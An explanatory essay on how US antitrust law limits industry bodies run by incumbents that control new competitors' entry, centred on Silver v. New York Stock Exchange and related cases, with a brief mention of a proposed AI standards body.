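# Antitrust limits on industry bodies run by incumbents that control the entry of new competitors

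## Industry bodies that decide who may compete, and the law that applies

An industry body is an organization that the firms in a market run or fund, and that sets rules for them, tests their products or admits members. Examples include a stock exchange governed by its member brokers, a local board of realtors, and a trade association that puts a seal of approval on gas heaters. Much of their work is routine and useful. Problems arise when established firms (the incumbents) control a body whose approval a new firm (the entrant) needs before it can compete with them. In the United States, antitrust law limits how incumbents may use that control.

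A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is an industry body charged by statute with writing and enforcing rules for its members. A government agency supervises it. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes FINRA as an industry-funded organization that oversees brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

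### Why a market might want one

Writing rules for a technical trade takes expertise, and most of the people who have it work for the firms that the rules will bind. An industry body can hire these people or borrow them from member firms. It can usually change a rule faster than a legislature can, and its members' fees pay for the work instead of taxes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Department of Justice, accepts much of this case for industry bodies. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC expects most reasonable codes of ethics to help competition or consumers, and it credits trade associations with services that cut their members' costs.

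A legislature may keep relying on an industry body even after it has failed, as Congress did with the American stock exchanges. Justice Goldberg recounted the history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the leading case on exclusion by a self-regulating body. For decades, courts had treated exchanges as private clubs with wide freedom to discipline their members. After the abuses of 1929, and their return in the summer of 1933, a House committee concluded that private leaders could not make the necessary changes without the government's help and protection. Yet the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the exchanges in charge of their ordinary rules, and the SEC was to step in where they failed to protect investors. William O. Douglas, an SEC chairman and later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door", loaded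 and well oiled, in the hope of never using it.

Leading AI developers proposed a body of this kind in 2026. In July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for one modeled on FINRA. The most capable AI models would eventually have to pass the body's tests before release in the US market. In September, OpenAI announced that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight.

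When an industry regulates itself, the people best able to judge a newcomer's product tend to work for the companies that will lose sales if the product is good. They may still judge it honestly, but an outsider will find it hard to tell an honest rejection from a self-interested one, because the stated reasons can be identical.

### Four ways to keep an entrant out

An industry body can exclude a competitor most directly by refusing or revoking its membership. Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest. It charged members and nonmembers the same prices, but members received a share of the profits as an annual rebate, so they paid less overall. In 1978 the members voted to expel a retailer, Pacific Stationery, without explanation, notice or a hearing. Pacific thought the others were punishing it for also running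 a wholesale business. The cooperative said the reason was Pacific's failure to report a change of ownership. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in the case, *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), contains the Court's most useful general discussion of group exclusion.

An industry body can also let a new competitor operate but deny it a shared service. Real-estate brokers in many American towns pool their listings in a Multiple Listing Service, so that a buyer's broker can see nearly every home for sale. Some realtor boards once used membership rules to keep certain brokers out of the pool, and courts struck those rules down because a broker could hardly market a home without access to the pool. According to the FTC, several services later admitted brokers who would list a home for a flat fee and leave the rest of the sale to the owner, but kept those brokers' listings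 off the popular home-sale websites.

An entrant that doesn't need membership in an industry body or access to its services may still need its certification. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke* (1961), a maker of gas burners sued after it failed to get a trade association's seal of approval. It alleged that gas utilities would not supply gas to burners without the seal. A company in that position can build its product and find willing customers but still be unable to sell to them.

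The least visible way for an industry body to keep out newcomers is to set costs and delays that only large firms can bear. Suppose an electrical-safety test costs $50,000 for each model of kettle. A manufacturer that sells a million of one model pays five cents per kettle, while a newcomer that sells a thousand pays $50 per kettle, which is probably more than the kettle's price. If the laboratory also has a six-month queue, the large manufacturer can keep selling last year's model while it waits, but the newcomer must pay rent and wages with nothing to sell. Because the same fee and queue apply to everyone, and the newcomer has no adverse decision to appeal against, cost and delay are harder to challenge than an open refusal, even where they harm competition just as much.

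### What the Sherman Act forbids

Two provisions of the U.S. Sherman Act of 1890 apply to these bodies. Section 1 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court long ago read this to cover only unreasonable restraints, because the literal words would outlaw almost any business deal. Even two people who form a partnership restrain trade in some sense, as the FTC points out.

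Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so it does not stop a single company from refusing to do business with another. When competitors agree to refuse another firm something it needs, lawyers call it a group boycott, or a concerted refusal to deal. An admissions committee can carry out a group boycott by turning down an applicant.

An agreement is usually easy to prove against an industry body, because its members have already promised to follow its rules. In *Silver*, the stock exchange's members had agreed to obey its directives when they joined, before any question arose about the firm they later cut off. The U.S. Supreme Court still treated their refusal to deal with the firm as collective. A member therefore gains little by arguing that it only followed the rules. The Sherman Act also counts associations as "persons", so an entrant can sue the body itself as well as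 its member firms.

Section 2 makes it an offence to monopolize a market, to attempt to do so, or to conspire with others to do so. The first two offences need no agreement, so section 2 can apply to a single dominant firm or a body that acts on its own. According to the legal handbook chapter *Monopolization and Related Offenses*, a monopolization claim requires that the defendant has monopoly power and that it gained, strengthened or kept that power by exclusionary conduct, rather than through a better product, business skill or historical accident.

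Market power is the ability to raise prices, cut output or exclude rivals without losing enough business to make it unprofitable. Monopoly power is a stronger form of market power. The Supreme Court has defined it as "the power to control prices or exclude competition", and has held that section 2 requires more than the market power that matters under section 1. The U.S. Department of Justice collected these definitions in a 2008 report that it later withdrew, but the Court's rulings do not depend on the report. Section 1 is usually more important for industry bodies, because it requires less power and the membership supplies the agreement.

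### Who can sue, and for what

The Department of Justice can prosecute violations of either section as felonies. The maximum penalties are normally $100 million for a corporation, and $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. According to the FTC, most criminal cases concern clear and intentional violations such as price fixing. The FTC can bring civil cases against the same conduct under its own statute, and most states also have antitrust laws.

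An excluded firm can sue without waiting for any of them. Section 4 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust statute, entitles anyone whose business or property is injured by an antitrust violation to three times the damages, plus the costs of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. An entrant that proves $2 million in lost profits recovers $6 million in damages. That is a serious threat to the members of an industry body, though an entrant that has never traded will struggle to prove what it would have earned.

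Section 16 of the same Act may be more useful to such a firm. It entitles a private party to an injunction, a court order that forbids or undoes the conduct, even if the loss is only threatened. *Injunctive relief for private parties* (U.S. Code, 2024) lets the plaintiff ask for a preliminary injunction before trial if it posts a bond and shows an immediate danger of irreparable loss. Speed matters a great deal. The plaintiffs in *Silver* sued in April 1959 and won in the Supreme Court in May 1963, and few young companies can survive four years outside their market.

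### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Courts have two main ways to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable, and the choice between them often settles the case.

Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal without proof of their effect on the market. Price fixing among competitors is the standard example. Once the plaintiff proves the agreement, the defendants cannot defend it by arguing that their prices were fair or their motives good. The U.S. Supreme Court reserves the rule for practices that "always or almost always" tend to restrict competition and reduce output. One reason for the rule is that a long trial over each agreement wastes money if nearly every agreement of that type does harm. Another is that businesses benefit from a clear rule.

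The rule of reason weighs an agreement's actual harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A court applying it examines the market, the defendants' power in that market, and whether they reasonably needed the restriction to achieve something useful. For example, two listing services might both exclude flat-fee brokers, but one carries nearly every home for sale in its town, while the other carries a tenth of those in its town and competes with several other services. In the first town, the exclusion may keep a cheaper kind of broker out of business. In the second, those brokers can list elsewhere, and home sellers may not notice the exclusion.

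Group boycotts don't fit neatly under either test. Older decisions treated them as illegal per se with few qualifications, and the FTC still tells businesses flatly that boycotts to keep a firm out of a market are illegal. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* sets a narrower rule. The Court observed that in the boycotts earlier courts had condemned per se, the group often cut its target off from a supply, facility or market that the target needed in order to compete, frequently dominated the market, and generally had no plausible argument that the exclusion made the market work better. A purchasing cooperative is different because it helps small shops buy cheaply and needs some rules about who belongs. So the Court required a plaintiff challenging an expulsion from such a cooperative to show first that the group has market power or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition.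 Without that showing, the rule of reason applies.

### What changes when membership is compulsory

A voluntary body's refusal can cost a business little, as Pacific Stationery's figures suggest. In its last year as a member of the cooperative, Pacific received about $10,000 in rebates, roughly 0.13% of its fiscal 1978 sales of about $7.6 million. The Court of Appeals thought that Pacific had also lost the use of the cooperative's warehousing and fast order-filling, but the Supreme Court found no allegations in the record of competitive harm beyond the lost rebates. After its expulsion, Pacific could still trade and buy from the cooperative.

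If the law had required every office-supply retailer to belong, the same vote would have put the whole $7.6 million at risk. A firm that a voluntary club turns away can trade without the club, join a competing one, or start its own. A club that keeps rejecting good firms also risks strengthening a rival club that admits them. A compulsory body faces no such check. A firm it refuses cannot trade at all, and a firm it keeps waiting cannot trade until the wait ends, so a slow procedure excludes firms even when every application eventually succeeds. Brokerage works this way today, because federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to join FINRA.

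Membership or certification that is legally voluntary can be compulsory in practice. No law required Harold Silver's two Texas brokerage firms to join the New York Stock Exchange, and neither had. One of them soon stopped operating after the Exchange made its members cut their private telephone lines to it, and the firm blamed the loss of those lines. A certificate that no statute requires can be just as necessary as one required by law if every insurer or large customer insists on it.

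When a statute requires businesses to get an industry body's permission to trade, an excluded entrant can easily show that the body controls something essential to competing, which is the question in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*. But the body can also argue, as a private club cannot, that a legislature chose to give it this power and accepted some loss of competition as a result. Incumbents can abuse this power as readily as any other. IR Global's *Group Boycotts Under US Antitrust Law* recounts how dentists on North Carolina's state dental board used its authority against non-dentists who offered competing teeth-whitening services. The FTC brought an antitrust case against the board even though it was a state agency.

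## What Silver v. New York Stock Exchange decided

Harold Silver opened a bond dealership, Municipal Securities, in Dallas in 1955. In 1958 he set up a second company, Municipal Securities, Inc., to trade corporate stocks. According to the District Court, the two had 23 employees between them in February 1959. The bond firm had handled about $54.6 million of transactions in 1958, and the stock company about $6.9 million in the seven months to February 1959. Both had registered with the SEC and belonged to the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the self-regulatory body that preceded FINRA, but neither was a member of the New York Stock Exchange.

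The new company traded stocks "over the counter", which means that dealers traded directly with one another instead of on an exchange. There was no trading floor, so a dealer learned the current price by asking other dealers. The fastest way to ask was over a private wire, a telephone line that connected two trading desks at the flip of a switch. A dealer without wires got prices late, and other dealers who found him hard to reach traded with someone else. The wires cost little. Silver's bond firm paid $5 and $6 a month for two of its own, and the member firms at the other end paid for the new company's wires.

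The Exchange's rules required members to get its consent for any wire to a nonmember. In the summer of 1958 the Exchange temporarily approved the stock company's wires and began its usual investigation of the applicant. On February 12, 1959, it withdrew the approval and, without warning Silver, ordered its members to disconnect both of his firms. He found out the next morning, when one of the member firms telephoned him.

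Silver called the Exchange, travelled to New York, and wrote to its president, Keith Funston, asking for the charges and a chance to answer them. Staff told him that the Exchange never gave reasons for such decisions. Funston replied that he could understand why Silver wanted to know, and that the Exchange had investigated very thoroughly. Chase Manhattan Bank and others wrote to vouch for Silver's firms, but the Exchange did not change its decision. The wires were gone by early March. The stock company soon stopped operating and the bond firm shrank. Silver attributed both to slow quotations, the inconvenience to other traders, and the stigma of the Exchange's disapproval. He died while the case was on appeal, and his widow continued it.

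### How the lower courts ruled

District Judge Frederick van Pelt Bryan ruled for Silver in 1961 without a trial, because nobody disputed the basic facts. He held that the members' joint refusal was a group boycott and illegal per se. The Exchange had argued that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required it to police its members, and that antitrust law could not punish it for obeying. Bryan thought this went too far, because he read the Act as giving the Exchange authority over trading in its listed securities and its members' ethics, but no say in whom members dealt with over the counter. He issued a permanent injunction to protect the wires and left the amount of damages to a later trial.

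The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, reversed him in 1962 by two votes to one. Judge Hays wrote that the Act covered members' over-the-counter business as well. He concluded that the Sherman Act did not apply because the Exchange had acted within the general scope of its authority, even if this particular decision was arbitrary. He worried that an exchange facing antitrust damages for every mistake would stop disciplining anyone. But he did not defend the secrecy. He wrote that the Exchange's procedure "may well be characterized as arbitrary", and he left Silver free to seek a remedy outside antitrust law. Judge Waterman dissented. Congress had explicitly exempted dealers' associations such as the NASD from antitrust law in 1938, and he thought this should make judges slow to infer an exemption for exchanges.

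The Supreme Court rejected the all-or-nothing approach of both lower courts, which had held that antitrust law applied in full if the wire rule was outside the Exchange's authority and not at all if it was within it. The federal government's Solicitor General argued on Silver's side in the Supreme Court.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

Justice Goldberg, writing for the majority, first considered the case as if Congress had never passed the Securities Exchange Act. On that assumption, the Exchange and its members had engaged in a group boycott that was illegal per se, because they had together taken away a service that Silver's firms needed to compete.

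In footnote 5, the U.S. Supreme Court said the members were not excused just because they were keeping their promise to obey the Exchange. Their willingness to trade with Silver by other means did not excuse them either, because they had jointly withheld a service that mattered to his business. An industry body can therefore be liable for withholding a single service from a firm that it otherwise leaves alone.

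Goldberg next asked whether the Act justified the boycott. He agreed with the Second Circuit that the wire rules were part of the Exchange's duties under the Act, which required an exchange to have rules that protected investors and to discipline members who dealt unfairly. A member that traded over a private wire with a dishonest or underfunded firm could lose its customers' money, and the public might then lose confidence in the Exchange. So Bryan had been wrong to treat such rules as outside the Exchange's authority, and in principle the Exchange could cut off an unreliable outsider.

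Goldberg disagreed with the Second Circuit about what followed from this. The Securities Exchange Act contained no exemption from antitrust law, and judges are reluctant to find that Congress repealed one statute by passing another that does not mention it. He held that the Act displaced the Sherman Act only where necessary to make the Securities Exchange Act work, and even then "only to the minimum ...".

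How much immunity from antitrust law the Exchange needed depended on who else oversaw it. The SEC could order it to change its rules on a list of subjects, but could not review how it applied them to a particular firm. If the courts could not review this either, nobody would check whether the Exchange had injured a competitor without a good regulatory reason. Goldberg concluded that antitrust suits could provide that check without interfering with the Act.

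Justice Goldberg admitted that this put the Exchange in an awkward position. Self-regulation inherently restrains trade, including by limiting who may join, and without SEC guidance the Exchange could not know in advance which of its actions a court would find excessive. Goldberg thought the rule of reason was flexible enough to give it "breathing space". This seems to conflict with his statement that the boycott was illegal per se. He probably meant that courts should judge an exchange's conduct for reasonableness when it serves the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act, and apply the per se rule when it does not.

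The Court then had to decide whether the Act justified the way the Exchange had cut these wires. The Exchange had refused to tell Silver what he was accused of or to hear his answer, and Goldberg could find no purpose of the Act that the refusal served. He reasoned that an exchange that must state its charges will hesitate to make ones it cannot support, that the outsider's reply will often dispose of information gathered behind his back, and that a court reviewing the decision needs to know the grounds for it. By turning down Silver's requests, the Exchange had exceeded its authority under the Act and so lost the protection the Act might have given it. Without that protection, cutting the wires was an illegal boycott, and the Court ruled for Silver without considering whether the Exchange's reasons were good.

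The Exchange had argued that if it disclosed its reasons and sources, the people it accused might sue it and its informants for defamation, an objection that designers of industry bodies still raise. Goldberg replied that defamation law already gives such communications some protection, and that the Exchange could limit a hearing to the parties and the necessary witnesses. He also did not accept that hearings would be too slow, because the Exchange's constitution guaranteed notice and a hearing to any member accused of breaking its rules, and misconduct by a member presumably called for equally prompt action.

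### Footnote 12: what if an agency reviews each decision?

Much of this argument rests on a gap in the 1934 Act that Congress did not repeat in the Maloney Act of 1938. The Maloney Act, which led to the creation of the NASD, gave the SEC power to review that body's decisions in individual cases. Jennings (1964), in *Self-Regulation in the Securities Industry*, explained that this power covered refusals of membership as well as discipline, and that the SEC could use it on its own initiative or at the request of the person affected.

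In footnote 12 Goldberg wrote that "a different case" would arise if the SEC could review an exchange's rulings in the same way and the courts could then review the SEC's decisions. He did not say how that case should be decided. Silver's firms were NASD members, so if the NASD had disciplined them in 1959, they could have appealed to the SEC and then to a federal court. An antitrust suit as well might have repeated the agency's work or produced an order that contradicted it.

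The footnote does not guarantee immunity to every body whose decisions go to an agency. Goldberg objected that nothing in the 1934 Act "performs the antitrust function" of catching unjustified injuries to competition, and an agency that asks only whether a body followed its own rules would not perform that function either. But the footnote mentions only agency jurisdiction and judicial review, not what the agency must look for, and the Court had to return to the subject in later immunity cases.

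The gap may also have been smaller in practice than on paper. Reardon (1964), in *Antitrust—Clayton Act—Stock Exchange Held Liable under Antitrust Laws*, cited a brief in which the government told the Court that the SEC would ordinarily consider a complaint from someone harmed by an exchange's rule, if the allegations were substantial. Exchange officials had also testified to Congress that they informally reported all their disciplinary actions to the agency. Neither practice would have helped Silver much, because he was challenging a decision rather than a rule, and an informal report gave him nothing to appeal.

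Jennings doubted that the exchanges could keep operating under constant threat of antitrust suits. He proposed that Congress exempt them and, in return, give both members and nonmembers a hearing before the exchange's governing body and an appeal to the SEC.

### The concurrence and the dissent

Justice Clark agreed with the result in a single sentence adopting the reasoning of Judge Bryan and of Judge Waterman's dissent. His view would have given Silver more than the majority did, because if the Exchange had no authority over its members' over-the-counter dealings with honest outsiders, a hearing could not have made the order lawful.

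Justice Stewart, joined by Justice Harlan, dissented, though he accepted most of Goldberg's argument. He agreed that the boycott would have been illegal in an ordinary commercial setting, that making the wire rules was part of the Exchange's job, and that the Act contained no express exemption. He objected that the last five pages of the majority opinion turned an antitrust case into one about notice and hearings, which the parties had neither briefed nor argued. He wrote that if an exchange disconnected a swindler without a hearing, the majority's rule would let the swindler collect treble damages, and the exchange could not defend itself even by proving the fraud conclusively.

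Stewart would have exempted an exchange from antitrust liability for anything it did in good faith to carry out its statutory duty. The exchange would still have been liable if it conspired with outsiders or tried to monopolize, as would members who conspired to use the exchange to suppress competition.

He objected that the Court had swapped one question for another, and he was right that liability under the Sherman Act does not normally depend on procedure. He cited a 1941 case in which the Court condemned a boycott by a guild of dress designers, even though the guild had set up trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a garment was a copy. If careful procedure cannot make an illegal boycott lawful, it is strange that a lawful boycott should become illegal because its procedure was careless.

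Justice Stewart conceded in dissent that the boycott was illegal unless the Securities Exchange Act excused it. He and the majority disagreed about whether the Act did. Justice Goldberg reasoned for the majority that a body that conceals its reasons cannot show that the excuse applies. The majority therefore does not seem to have held that careless procedure made a lawful boycott illegal, and the record supports this reading.

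The Exchange disclosed its four reasons for the decision only after Silver had sued. The first was that the Silvers had sold some shares in 1955 after saying they had no present intention of selling. Bryan found that the SEC had known of the sale and acquiesced in it. The second was that Silver had left two companies off a long list of his past business connections, but the Exchange did not show that the omission was deliberate or important. The third was that the Defense Department had suspended the Silvers' security clearances in 1953. In June 1959 the Supreme Court held the program behind that suspension unauthorized because it gave people no chance to confront their accusers, and in 1960 the department erased its action from the record. The fourth was some "scurrilous" information about the couple, which the Exchange offered to show to the judge alone. Bryan said he would accept it only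 if the Silvers could see it and respond, and the Exchange never submitted it.

A hearing in February 1959 might not have saved the wires, because the clearances were still suspended and the ruling against the program was four months away. But Silver could have answered the points about the shares and the missing companies in an afternoon. The Supreme Court did not rule on any of the four reasons, so Bryan's assessment of them is one judge's view.

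Stewart's good-faith test would have worked badly on these facts. The evidence of the Exchange's motives was in its own files, and it fought to withhold some of them. Its members could also gain from weaker competition by nonmembers, since members handled more than half of over-the-counter business by dollar volume in fiscal 1961. No court found that they had cut off Silver to hurt a competitor, but Silver could hardly have proved bad faith without knowing what he was accused of.

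The dissent is stronger on damages. Reardon, who also disliked the result, argued that treble damages were the wrong penalty for a missing hearing. He preferred an injunction, or damages for breach of a duty to treat people fairly. Goldberg answered that no later inquiry can reliably work out what a timely hearing would have found, so a wronged firm might go uncompensated if it first had to prove that the decision was wrong on the merits. That is persuasive for a firm like Silver's, where the facts were open to dispute, but much less so for a proven swindler. Goldberg also did not explain how a court should measure the losses of a firm that a fair hearing would have excluded anyway. In practice, an exchange can easily avoid the problem by telling the swindler the charge and listening to his reply. The majority also expected courts to turn away outsiders who had not protested in time.

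### When the accused person admits the charges

The Second Circuit's *Cowen v. New York Stock Exchange* (1967) involved someone closer to Stewart's swindler. Max Cowen worked for a brokerage that belonged to the Exchange. Early in 1961 he bought convertible bonds from three sisters, the daughters of a client who had died. He paid less than the market price, knowing that their father had co-owned the bonds and that someone had signed the father's name on them after his death. He then converted the bonds into stock and sold it at a profit through an account in his wife's name at another brokerage.

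When Cowen's employer found out, the firm's president questioned him. Cowen admitted everything and handed over his $500 profit. The firm returned the money to the sisters and dismissed him. He later sued for treble damages. He alleged that the Exchange had ordered the firm to fire him and to tell bonding companies why, and he argued that under *Silver* the Exchange could not defend such an order without having given him a hearing.

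The Second Circuit assumed that the Exchange had forced the dismissal and still ruled against Cowen. Judge Hays wrote the opinion, as he had written the one the Supreme Court reversed in *Silver*. Unlike Silver, who had asked for the charges and never got them, Cowen knew exactly what the charges were and had conceded that they were true, so there was "no occasion for a hearing". It made no difference that he had learned of them from his employer rather than the Exchange. The court then looked at the substance, which the Supreme Court had declined to do in Silver's case. Cowen's conduct plainly fell short of what the Act and the Exchange's rules required, so the Exchange could rely on the Act as its defense.

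*Cowen* therefore lets an industry body exclude a swindler without a hearing if he confesses, but it does not cover one who denies everything. It also does not settle the harder case of a person who admits the facts but has a good argument that they broke no rule, or that exclusion is too heavy a penalty. Hays did not need to consider this, because Cowen's conduct was so clearly improper. An industry body that skips the hearing whenever someone admits a fact would be reading the decision too broadly.

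### What *Silver* does not establish

In the main text of his *Silver* opinion, Goldberg wrote that the antitrust laws do not impose the requirement of notice and a hearing, and that the Exchange had instead gone beyond what the 1934 Act allowed. But in one footnote he referred to safeguards that the antitrust laws "make imperative in cases like this", and in another to rights "required under the antitrust laws". This wording partly explains why *Silver* is easily remembered as giving everyone a right to a hearing. The Court adopted the main text's position in 1985, when it held that antitrust law does not itself require joint ventures to provide any process.

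Under *Silver*, the lack of a hearing helps an excluded firm only if the firm asked for an explanation and the industry body relies on a regulatory statute to excuse the exclusion. The exclusion must also be one that antitrust law would condemn if no other statute applied. If a hobby club or small trade association with no such statute to rely on rejects someone without explanation, *Silver* by itself gives that person no antitrust claim.

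The case gives no right of admission. Silver wanted telephone lines to firms that were willing to provide them, and he never applied to join the Exchange. Justice Goldberg assumed that the Exchange could limit its membership and accepted that it could cut off outsiders for good reason.

In *Silver*, Goldberg also expressly left open whether a court should ask if an exclusion that followed a fair hearing was arbitrary, made in bad faith, unreasonable, or wrong by some other measure. This is probably the most important question in the case for anyone who runs an admissions process, because a body can write to applicants and hold hearings and still keep out a competitor on weak grounds.

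After the Supreme Court sent the case back, the Exchange settled the $1 million suit for $375,000. It had already suspended its private-wire rule in September 1961, three months after Bryan's opinion. According to Jennings, the Supreme Court's decision led the Exchange to stop refusing nonmembers its stock ticker and to supply it to anyone who paid the standard rate.

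## How to judge a refusal of membership or access

The New York Stock Exchange could at least point to a statute that required it to police its members. A news agency or a buying cooperative usually has no such statute, and courts judge its refusals under ordinary antitrust law. They ask, roughly in this order:

1. Did separate competitors agree on the refusal, or on the rule behind it?
2. Does the body have market power, or control something that rivals need in order to compete?
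3. Is there a plausible reason to think that the rule makes the market work better?
4. What has the rule actually done to competition, and would a milder rule have served the same purpose?

If the answer to the first question is "no", a claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act fails. If the first two answers are "yes" and the third is "no", a court will probably treat the refusal as illegal per se without asking the fourth. Courts reach the fourth question in many cases because most industry bodies can offer a respectable reason for their rules.

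### Did separate competitors agree?

The 32 teams of the National Football League licensed their trademarks to a company they controlled, which gave Reebok the exclusive right to make caps with team logos. According to Wolters Kluwer's *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League*, the deal shut out American Needle and every other cap maker. When American Needle sued, the league argued that its teams acted as a single firm when they licensed their logos and so could not conspire with each other.

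The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this defence in May 2010. It found that the teams were "separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests", a test quoted in Kelley Drye's *Supreme Court Holds in NFL Case*, because they compete for fans, ticket sales and players as well as on the field. The Congressional Research Service's *NFL, Member Teams Not a “Single Entity” Immune to Prosecution* said the case could have upset decades of antitrust law, presumably because other groups of competitors might have escaped section 1 by setting up a joint company. Under the ruling, five trucking firms that incorporate a shared depot still count as separate firms under section 1 when the depot turns away a sixth.

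*American Needle* established that the members of a joint body can conspire, but an entrant must still prove that they did. In *N. Am. Soccer League, LLC v. U.S. Soccer Fed'n, Inc*, Judge Wesley (2018) explained for the Second Circuit that the proof required depends on what the entrant challenges. If it challenges a rule that the members adopted, the adoption is direct evidence of an agreement. If it alleges a wider conspiracy in which the rule is only one tool, the adoption is circumstantial evidence, and the entrant needs further evidence that tends to rule out independent decisions.

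The difference can decide whether a court dismisses a case early. Relevent Sports, a promoter that wanted to stage foreign soccer leagues' matches in the United States, challenged the 2018 policy that blocked them. A trial judge dismissed the suit because Relevent had not alleged a separate agreement to adopt the policy. In 2023 the Second Circuit revived the suit, holding that a plaintiff who challenges the policy itself does not need to allege such an agreement.

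An industry body may try to avoid the problem by making a rule optional. The National Association of Realtors let local listing services choose whether to adopt a rule that kept their listings on a separate display from all others. Zillow redesigned its website with separate displays. Real Estate Exchange (REX), a low-fee brokerage that has since closed, had homes on Zillow that were not in a Multiple Listing Service, and it complained that these homes lost traffic after the redesign.

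REX lost its appeal in the Ninth Circuit's *Real Estate Exchange Inc v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025). According to Inman's *REX Loses Appeal In Long-Running Lawsuit Against NAR, Zillow* (2025), the judges found no direct or circumstantial evidence that Zillow and the association had acted together. Real Estate News' *Supreme Court declines REX-Zillow case, ending lengthy fight* (2025) reported that the courts had relied on the fact that the rule was optional and that Zillow had decided on the redesign itself.

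A body that relabels its rules as recommendations may still face antitrust liability. The Ninth Circuit's decision is not precedent, and Real Estate Exchange argued in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that three other federal appeals courts treat even an optional rule as a possible conspiracy. That is the losing party's account of the law, and the Supreme Court left the point unsettled when it declined to hear the case.

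### Does the body control something that rivals need?

At the start of the twentieth century, a railroad could not in practice enter St. Louis without using the bridges, ferry or tracks of the Terminal Railroad Association. Some of the railroads serving the city owned the association, and a newcomer needed their unanimous consent to join them. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court judged the arrangement's legality by how much control the owners had over facilities that commerce was "compelled to use", how they had obtained that control, and how they exercised it.

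The Court did not break up the association, because a shared terminal was useful to everyone. It required the owners to admit any other railroad to joint ownership on an equal footing with them. A railroad that did not want to become an owner could use the terminal on reasonable terms.

Most industry bodies control something valuable that a determined rival could manage without. *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) shows that refusing access to it can still violate antitrust law.

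The Associated Press (AP) is a cooperative that gathers news and distributes it to its members, then more than 1,200 newspapers. Each member had to send AP the news that arose in its district. Neither AP nor its members could supply that news to outsiders, so a newspaper that could not join had no access to AP's reporters or the members' local news. The members published 1,179 of the country's 1,803 English-language dailies and accounted for about 83% of total circulation.

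If a newspaper would compete with no existing member, AP's board could elect it without charging it anything. A competitor of an existing member faced much stricter rules, which AP had changed several times under legal pressure. Originally, the member could veto its rival. After the Illinois Supreme Court held that AP was restraining trade, AP moved to New York and replaced the veto with a "right of protest", which only a vote of four-fifths of all the members could override. In 1942, after the Justice Department had begun to investigate, AP reduced the required vote to a majority of those voting. The trial judges noted the timing in *United States v. Associated Press* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1943).

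The 1942 bylaws still let a member make its rival's application very expensive. If the member consented, the board could admit the rival as it would any other applicant. If the member objected, the applicant had to win the vote and pay 10% of all the money AP had collected since October 1900 from members in the same city and field (morning, evening or Sunday papers). For a new morning paper, the payment was $1,432,142.73 in New York and $416,631.90 in Chicago. The applicant also had to give up any exclusive rights to other news services and, if the objecting member asked, have those services supplied to that member on the same terms. The trial judges found that the payments were designed partly to compensate existing members for the new competition.

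AP members' voting power was also less equal than its cooperative form suggested. Members who owned AP bonds had extra votes in board elections, and in 1942, 99 of the 1,247 members owned more than half the bonds by value. The trial court found that the bondholders' votes decided who became a director. Anyone judging an industry body should therefore check who elects its board, even if every firm in the industry is a member.

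The U.S. Supreme Court held the Associated Press (AP) bylaws illegal on their face, so the government did not need to prove their effect on any particular newspaper. AP had argued that its service was not indispensable, because other agencies sold news and some papers did well without AP. Justice Black replied that such a test would leave the Sherman Act without practical effect. Papers with AP service controlled 96% of the morning circulation in the United States. The trial judges had written that a monopolist can seldom shut out its rivals altogether, and that its monopoly is measured by "the handicap he can impose".

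The alternatives were also less open than AP suggested. In 26 cities the existing newspapers had contracts with AP and with its two main rivals, United Press and International News Service. The rivals' contracts required a new paper that wanted their news to pay large sums to the papers that already received it. An entrant should look for such clauses before accepting that it could have bought the service elsewhere.

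The trial court's judgment in *U.S. vs. The Associated Press, et al*, issued in January 1944 by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, cancelled AP's admission bylaws but did not require AP to accept every applicant. AP could still restrict membership through new bylaws if they met two conditions. They had to deny members who competed with an applicant any power to impose or waive conditions on its admission, and they had to state that AP would not consider how admission might affect the applicant's ability to compete with those members. Until AP complied, it could not enforce its bans on supplying news to outsiders.

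AP's side objected that no one could know whether members had considered competition when they voted. The Supreme Court answered that it assumed AP would carry out the decree faithfully, and that the trial court could step in if it did not. This answer is rather weak, because members need not explain their votes, whereas anyone can check the bylaws to see whether a competitor has special power over an application. The second condition is much easier to enforce if the people who decide have no newspaper of their own.

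### Is there a plausible reason for the rule?

The payment AP required was hard to justify as good management because it applied only to applicants that competed with members. An applicant's honesty and ability to pay its bills do not depend on whether a member prints a paper in the same city. A useful test of any admission rule is whether the body would still want it if the applicant competed with no member. A rule that passes may still exclude too many firms, but it probably has some purpose beyond protecting members.

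The rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* passes this test. Pacific Stationery had belonged to the cooperative since 1958. In 1974 the cooperative barred members from running both retail and wholesale businesses, but exempted existing members such as Pacific. Control of Pacific changed hands in 1977, and the new owners did not officially notify the cooperative's directors, apparently in breach of another bylaw. The cooperative expelled Pacific in 1978.

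The U.S. Supreme Court thought the notification rule could help the cooperative check whether its members were creditworthy. A cooperative that sells supplies to its members has good reason to know who owns those members, whether or not they compete with one another. Pacific had also not tried to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled anything essential. The Court therefore refused to condemn the expulsion per se and sent the case back for review under the rule of reason.

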